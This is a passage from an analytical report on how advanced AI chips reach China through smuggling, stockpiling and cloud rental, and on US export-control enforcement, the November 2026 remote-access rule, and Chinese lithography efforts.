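Epoch's main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80% for the detection rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight. The two ranges have almost the same median (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate. Epoch's published estimate from this method has a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is closer to what an 80% rate would give than to what a 60% rate would give, although other uncertainties also widen the interval.

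The median estimate of a 25% detection rate is based partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. Epoch argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it is still an analogy, and nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

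### Counting the chips on sale in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. In mid-2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters wrote less about the market. A typical vendor might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch assumes vendors handle about 82% of the trade.

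With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, the total for 2024 is:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Epoch's simulation gives a somewhat higher estimate because a few very large vendors can greatly increase the total. Its median for the two years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on indictments, and got 660,000. The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring. But averaging also narrowed the interval, raising its lower end to 290,000, which is above the lower end of either estimate. For a reader who trusts only one of the methods, that method's wider interval is more appropriate.

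Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at ChinaTalk projected that figure forward to cover 2025. The table uses the versions that Epoch compared with its own estimate, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
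| H100-equivalents, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch's figures are higher partly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer chips, with Blackwells making up about half of the 2025 total. That share fits the Supermicro indictment and a Financial Times investigation of the Chinese market. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch based its count of vendors on CNAS's model, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

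### Evidence since April 2026

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on informants or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's April study, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling because exporters in Malaysia had good reason to disguise the servers, while importers in China had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

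The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 each. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as different rules for recording goods in transit. The gap can't be added to Epoch's total, because both may include some of the same chips. But it makes the lowest estimates less likely, since a single route could account for more than half of Epoch's lower bound.

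Public records of individual shipments capture far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade data. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The purchases were small, but they show that some smuggled chips reach the users the controls are most meant to stop.

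On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server had the usual eight chips, that was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. Most of the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, so the authorities took about two years to bring charges.

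In a much larger alleged case, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The chips in Epoch's Megaspeed case were mostly Blackwells, so the two allegations may overlap very little. If both are true and concern the same years, Epoch's April list contained only about half of the smuggling now alleged, and 80% is much too high an estimate of the detection rate.

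### Stockpiles from before the rules

Chinese companies could buy chips legally before they were restricted. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded the AI company DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s when the first controls took effect in October 2022. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so these were equivalent to about 3,150 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier for GPT-4, they could have done the computing needed to train that model in about eight months.

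Nvidia's H20 made much larger legal purchases possible. Between its introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025, Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. They paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $17,700 for the chips in the Supermicro case. Even if smugglers doubled the original price, which is at the upper end of what they charge, a buyer who mainly wanted arithmetic speed would have got more of it per dollar on the illegal market. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, however, because the chip has good memory for its speed.

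When the United States banned H20 sales to China, some buyers turned to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China between April and July 2025. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once the United States allowed H20 sales again. Tighter export rules can therefore increase smuggling, which offsets some of their effect.

China has also stockpiled parts for its own AI chips. TSMC made processors that ended up with Huawei, even though the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Intermediaries placed the orders, and TSMC alerted Washington in October 2024. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies this way. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million would be enough for about a million chips before losses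 in packaging.

These processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States restricted in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung and mostly before the rule. At eight stacks per chip, that would supply about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Neither figure comes from an audited inventory. If they are roughly right, Huawei had enough memory for all the TSMC-made processors, with some left for Chinese-made ones.

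Legally buying memory before a ban and illegally hiding the real customer from TSMC both gave Huawei more time to find replacement suppliers. Governments could have reduced the stockpiling by making new rules take effect as soon as they announced them.

### What a leak of this size does

Epoch puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about as much as xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the time. The same percentage of the world's highly enriched uranium would be a catastrophe:

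1,240,000 kg × 0.03 ÷ 28 kg ≈ 1,300 significant quantities

Even one of those could be enough for a bomb, and the recipient could keep the uranium for generations. A nuclear control system that lost 3% of its material would have failed completely.

The effect on an AI programme depends on how many of the chips one developer can bring together. A single cluster of 660,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than 70 times as many as it took to train GPT-4. A cluster of that size would put its owner among the world's leading developers.

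But many smuggled chips go to scattered buyers. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. CNAS cites one order of 2,400 chips. A company with that many H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that dozens of data centres planned in western China could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors in total, or a few thousand each on average. The Supermicro and Megaspeed chips would matter more if most went to one or two developers, but nobody has shown publicly where they ended up.

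Small clusters are still useful, though, because developers can test ideas and run finished models on them.

Smuggling has also narrowed the American lead in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If smuggled chips make up three of those ten percentage points, the American advantage is about seven to one and would have been about ten to one without smuggling. Smuggling has seriously weakened the controls, but they have still left China with much less computing power than the United States. China needs a continuing supply of newer smuggled chips to keep even this position, because the ones it already has become outdated.

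### Catching and punishing smugglers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is small for the task. CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, with about $55 million for enforcement. By comparison, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The enforcement budget had fallen when adjusted for inflation, even though the agency had taken on new rules for Russia and AI chips. The White House had asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget to $313 million.

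Limited staff and money help explain why investigations take so long. According to a timeline the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but had announced no charges by the time it published the timeline. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and that Commerce had not blacklisted it. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

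Penalties can be heavy. The California businessman could face about 20 years in prison if a court convicts him, and CNAS calculated that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. Whether that deters anyone depends on the chance of paying. In one deal on Epoch's list, a smuggler sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million. With a profit of $53 million and a possible penalty of $200 million, smuggling stops being worthwhile on average once the probability *d* of being caught and punished satisfies:

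d × 200 > (1 − d) × 53, or d > 21%

Epoch assumes a detection rate of 25%, which is barely above the break-even point. That rate includes cases that only journalists discovered, and a shell company abroad may never pay a fine, so the real chance of punishment is probably well below break-even. More inspectors would help more than higher maximum fines.

US authorities have become more active. The Justice Department says the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that penalties are 18 times as high as under President Biden. The penalty figure covers all export-control cases, so it doesn't show how much chip smugglers have paid.

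American agents also need help from the countries the chips pass through. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it has charged four people and four companies with defrauding server suppliers. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware).

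Malaysia has required permits for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips since 2025. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June and another 30, worth about $12.2 million, in October. These seizures show that customs checks can catch suspect shipments, but the October shipment was worth less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade data.

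Manufacturers could stop some diversion before the goods leave the factory. The buyer in the Supermicro case was in Bangkok, according to Engadget, and officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity the servers would need. Even at an H100's 1.275 kilowatts per chip, 80,000 chips would draw about 102 megawatts, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity, not a warning sign. Authorities have never accused Nvidia of helping smugglers. Asking a buyer to show where it will power so many chips would cost much less than a criminal investigation afterwards.

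### Checking where the chips are

Most of these investigations began long after the chips had left. In November 2026, for example, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips was found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, could trace its serial numbers only after this discovery. They led to a customer in Malaysia that had received the rack legally in late 2025 and had signed a promise not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

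Location checks could reveal a move much sooner. CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China, using the signal-delay method described earlier. For a chip meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, a reply to a server there within 10 milliseconds would be enough proof, since the closest part of mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that stops responding may only be broken or switched off, but if thousands stopped responding at one company, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

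The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking or counting advanced AI chips after export, according to Eastland. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill and the MATCH Act in the annual defence act, but neither had become law as of 4 December.

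The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. Eastland reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies specialising in AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

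The law's effect would depend on choices that Congress would leave to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement and several mechanisms to choose from. One option is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not come at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits for this reason. A remote check that runs every day would be harder to prepare for.

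Even a good system of location checks would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, and a skilled smuggler might still fake a chip's location. It also can't identify the user. A chip that passes every location check in Malaysia may still be rented over the internet to a developer in China. The system would mainly be useful for exposing large diversions early, while the supplier can still refuse the next order.

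## Renting restricted chips through the cloud

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a neighbouring country. US export law controlled where a chip went, but not who used it over a network. A developer in Beijing who trains a model in a Malaysian data centre uploads data and downloads the finished weights, so no chip crosses a border.

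The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule left unclear whether this covered a foreign data centre that sold computing time to Chinese customers. Many companies assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips.

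The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have narrowed the gap by requiring a licence for exports of advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its main exceptions. Eighteen allies and partners could import the chips freely. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and a single customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

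The Diffusion Rule also covered the models customers trained with the chips. It required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including some trained abroad on American chips, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. But in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The administration took 18 months to issue a replacement. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* says this delay allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

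### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Rented chips made up the largest share.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
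| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |

To estimate the rented share, ChinaTalk listed known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad. The most important is the one ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk gave each cluster a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the sum by a guessed factor to allow for undiscovered clusters. A companion article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million. This agreement supports the total more than the rented share, since a model needs the same amount of computing wherever its chips are.

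The other main estimate is much wider. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. She reached the upper figure by subtraction:

- The main chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025.
- About 16 million remain after removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips.
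- About 11 million remain after removing chips that cloud companies have set aside for leading American AI developers.
- About 9 million remain after sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers.

The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists have reported, while the upper figure of 9 million is the total that all customers together could rent. Chinese companies could reach it only if no one else rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate. It could easily be higher, since journalists are unlikely to have found every contract, but ChinaTalk's one million is far more plausible than several million.

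Even the low figure is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could not legally buy. King reports that the United States capped H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer, but that the cap did not apply to rented chips.

A ChinaTalk article doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. But distance to the customer hardly matters for a run inside one data centre, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other. Delays matter more if a developer combines chips at many sites. A reader of the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

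### Why nobody knows the true figure

Renting chips through the cloud leaves only a contract and a bill, which the cloud company keeps private, whereas smuggling can leave a discrepancy between two countries' customs records. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the requirement never took effect.

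Smaller cloud companies are even harder to survey. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking these companies for capacity, but could not find out how many companies had agreed. A customer may also rent through a subsidiary or a reseller in another country, so even the provider may not know who is using its chips.

Some governments are starting to collect more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would show how much capacity Malaysia has, but not who rents it. In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act in June. Cloud companies could report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department under the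 bill, but reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A company that earns a lot from a suspicious customer would have little reason to report it.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS issued a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS may revise it after receiving public comments, which are due by 18 January 2027.

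Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out how BIS tried to prevent three obvious ways round the limit:

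- An operator might divide the chips among several sites. BIS adds together "linked data centers", including sites joined only by a network, if they work as a single pool.
- A Chinese company might rent through an intermediary. The limit includes capacity rented by a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.
- An operator might import chips for permitted customers and later rent them to Chinese ones. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, which needs its own licence. Even chips that a data centre installed before the rule can therefore come under it, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

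Chip suppliers now have to check their customers' customers. A supplier must obtain the data centre's screening records, including checks on whether any Chinese person or company owns or controls its clients. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. This presumption addresses the problem in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, where the supplier could say it had no proof of wrongdoing.

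An exception covers computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social media use to rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate new text, images or software. An operator might find it hard to prove that a customer never used the same chips for anything else.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS will judge each application individually but has not published the criteria. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting when the 90 days end.

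The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk of smuggling there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Licence applications for the United Arab Emirates get a presumption of approval, and no licence is needed for users there that the United States has approved in advance. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad, and it formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

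### From 12 million TPP to 758 chips

BIS did not say how many chips make up 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit when it rents 758 H100s to the companies concerned. National Law Review made the same calculation for other chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
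|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

That is a low limit for training. At 30% of peak speed, 757 H100s would take almost three years to repeat GPT-4's training run and about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer that rented just under the limit from each of 57 separate data centres would have enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But if it used the chips together to train one model, BIS could argue that the sites were linked.

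ChinaTalk estimates the existing trade at one million H100-equivalents. Supplying that many would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, each just under the limit. Most of the trade therefore needs a licence or has to qualify for the exception. Without either, it must stop or it will break the rule.

A Chinese company could also rent chips in the United States. National Law Review concludes that the new rule does not apply to data centres there, because it covers exports and a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country. Most of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. A Chinese company may find it riskier to rent where American authorities can watch it, but the rule does not prevent it from doing so.

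### The dispute over legal authority

BIS also says that some of this renting was already illegal. It now interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to include any data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to disclose it themselves. If a Malaysian data centre bought 10,000 H100s for a Chinese customer that used 6,000 of them, the supplier needed a licence. If the customer used only 4,000, the supplier did not need one before November, although 4,000 is more than five times the new limit.

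WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule. The 2018 export-control law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS had supported a bill to extend it to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the change. BIS has a stronger legal case for refusing to license new chips for a data centre than for telling a foreign company how to use chips it already owns.

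That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle much of the argument. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations, but only after a finding that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Because the bill covers access rather than shipment, it might also let BIS regulate foreign customers of data centres in the United States.

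The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version, *S. 3519* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that support for new chip laws grew in November. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, but Eastland does not name the Remote Access Security Act among them. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

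### What a cloud company can stop

Renting chips to Chinese developers gives the United States more power over them than selling them chips does. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a company that sells a server cannot switch it off afterwards. The cloud company would also almost certainly notice a large training run, because the customer would owe it hundreds of millions of dollars.

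American policy in 2026 made poor use of this advantage. Washington approved the sale to China of about 880,000 chips that it could not have recalled after delivery. One condition of those sales, published in the Federal Register, made the Chinese buyers responsible for preventing unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The government knew very little about the chips that Chinese companies rented from American providers, although it could have asked those providers to monitor them or switch them off. Licences under the new rule could create a supervised rental market if BIS required operators to report what customers do. Refusing nearly all applications would take computing power away from Chinese companies sooner, but the government would lose the chance to see how they use it. Some of them would probably turn to smugglers, as buyers did after the H20 ban.

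Supervision also has to work before training ends, because the customer takes the weights away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Developers also save copies of a model during training. A provider can refuse future runs, but if it cuts off a 90-day run on day 60, the customer still has a partly trained model and can finish training it elsewhere.

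Uranium enrichment has long been sold as a similar service. A power company sends uranium to a supplier such as Urenco, pays to have it enriched, and gets back material for reactor fuel. The centrifuges stay with the supplier, which can refuse the next order. Iran invested in Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s, but the investment gave it no control over the machines, and after its 1979 revolution it never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

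An enrichment supplier can also limit what leaves the plant by enriching uranium to only 4 or 5%, which a customer without its own centrifuges can't turn into a bomb. The limit is less reassuring if the customer has centrifuges, because reaching 4% takes about three-quarters of the work of reaching 90%. But inspectors can still measure the material, the reactor uses it up, and the supplier can ask for the spent fuel back, as Russia did when it agreed to fuel Iran's Bushehr reactor.

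Cloud companies have no comparable limit on the models that leave their data centres. A customer's finished model is ready to use, and running it does not use it up. The closest equivalent to a cap on enrichment was the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It would have been hard to enforce, because someone can copy the weights in an afternoon, and it did not apply to published models. American rules limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent abroad, but they no longer control the resulting model.

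Cutting off a service can also persuade the customer to seek a domestic supply. Iran later cited its experience with Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips in February will have a similar reason to buy from Huawei.

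## Chinese replacements for foreign chips, memory and lithography

Chinese companies that lose access to foreign chips can turn to Huawei only if Huawei has enough chips to sell. To make AI chips at home, China needs lithography machines, a capable factory, high-bandwidth memory and a good design. By December 2026 Chinese firms had made some progress on each of these, but Chinese-made lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory were scarce or still in testing. Memory was probably limiting output the most.

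### Printing fine patterns without EUV

Light cannot print lines much finer than its own wavelength. For a single exposure, the limit is:

smallest half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. It is 1.35 for the best immersion DUV machines and 0.33 for standard EUV machines, which gives these limits:

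- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres

Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of chips and no longer match any dimension on them.

Factories get below the DUV limit through multi-patterning, which builds up one layer's pattern in several steps. The simplest version prints every second line, etches it, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Another version coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Repeating the coating and removal divides the original spacing by four. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (ordinary working memory), says it has reached a half-pitch of just under 12 nanometres with fourfold patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

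Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure has a 99% chance of causing no fatal defect. About 90% of chips survive (0.99¹⁰) if each layer needs one EUV exposure, compared with about 67% (0.99⁴⁰) if each needs four DUV exposures.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), cites reports that fewer than half of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Multi-patterning can't explain the whole difference, because TSMC also made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, which require multi-patterning at that size (Killian, 2026, *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*). SMIC's poorer access to other foreign tools probably explains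 some of the rest.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong, according to The News' *China reaches major milestone as domestic DUV chip tools enter mass production*. Those are small numbers for "mass production". The machines are also less reliable and perform worse than ASML's, and chipmakers may need many months to approve them for regular use.

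ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. If ASML and China both keep to their plans, Chinese output will grow from about 4% of ASML's to about 12%. Even then, 25 Chinese machines would add little to the 340 or more DUV machines already in Chinese factories. Some critical parts for the Chinese machines still come from Japan, which could restrict their export.

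A month before this news, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not produce immersion machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the planned deliveries as embarrassing for that forecast. Five machines a year is not commercial scale, so the forecast has not failed yet. If Chinese factories have 20 more in regular use by the end of 2027, the forecast will look too cautious.

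China has made more progress with chipmaking tools other than lithography machines. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition equipment. This is weak evidence of progress, since KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, but it fits the general pattern that lithography is the hardest step to replace.

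### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The team included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

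Mirrors are one of the main obstacles. A Chinese institute passed EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors are still less accurate and consistent than those of Zeiss, ASML's supplier.

A working prototype can also take many years to become a product. ASML took 18 years to go from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019 (Merien 2025, *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*). China should need less time, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. But even if it took half as long as ASML, counting from early 2025, it would not have commercial machines until 2034.

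In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a separate EUV light source and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. With the same optics and resist, a machine with a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer. The real gap is probably larger. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, the company seems to have measured the light where the plasma emits it, whereas ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected it. The company's other figures support that reading:

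1,000 watts of laser power × 2% converted to EUV light = 20 watts at the plasma

Langdao did not switch on its EUV light source at the exhibition, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its claims. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away.

Huawei confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV machines. The company published a summary of remarks by Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, who said that Chinese factories still depend on DUV. He gave no timetable, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*.

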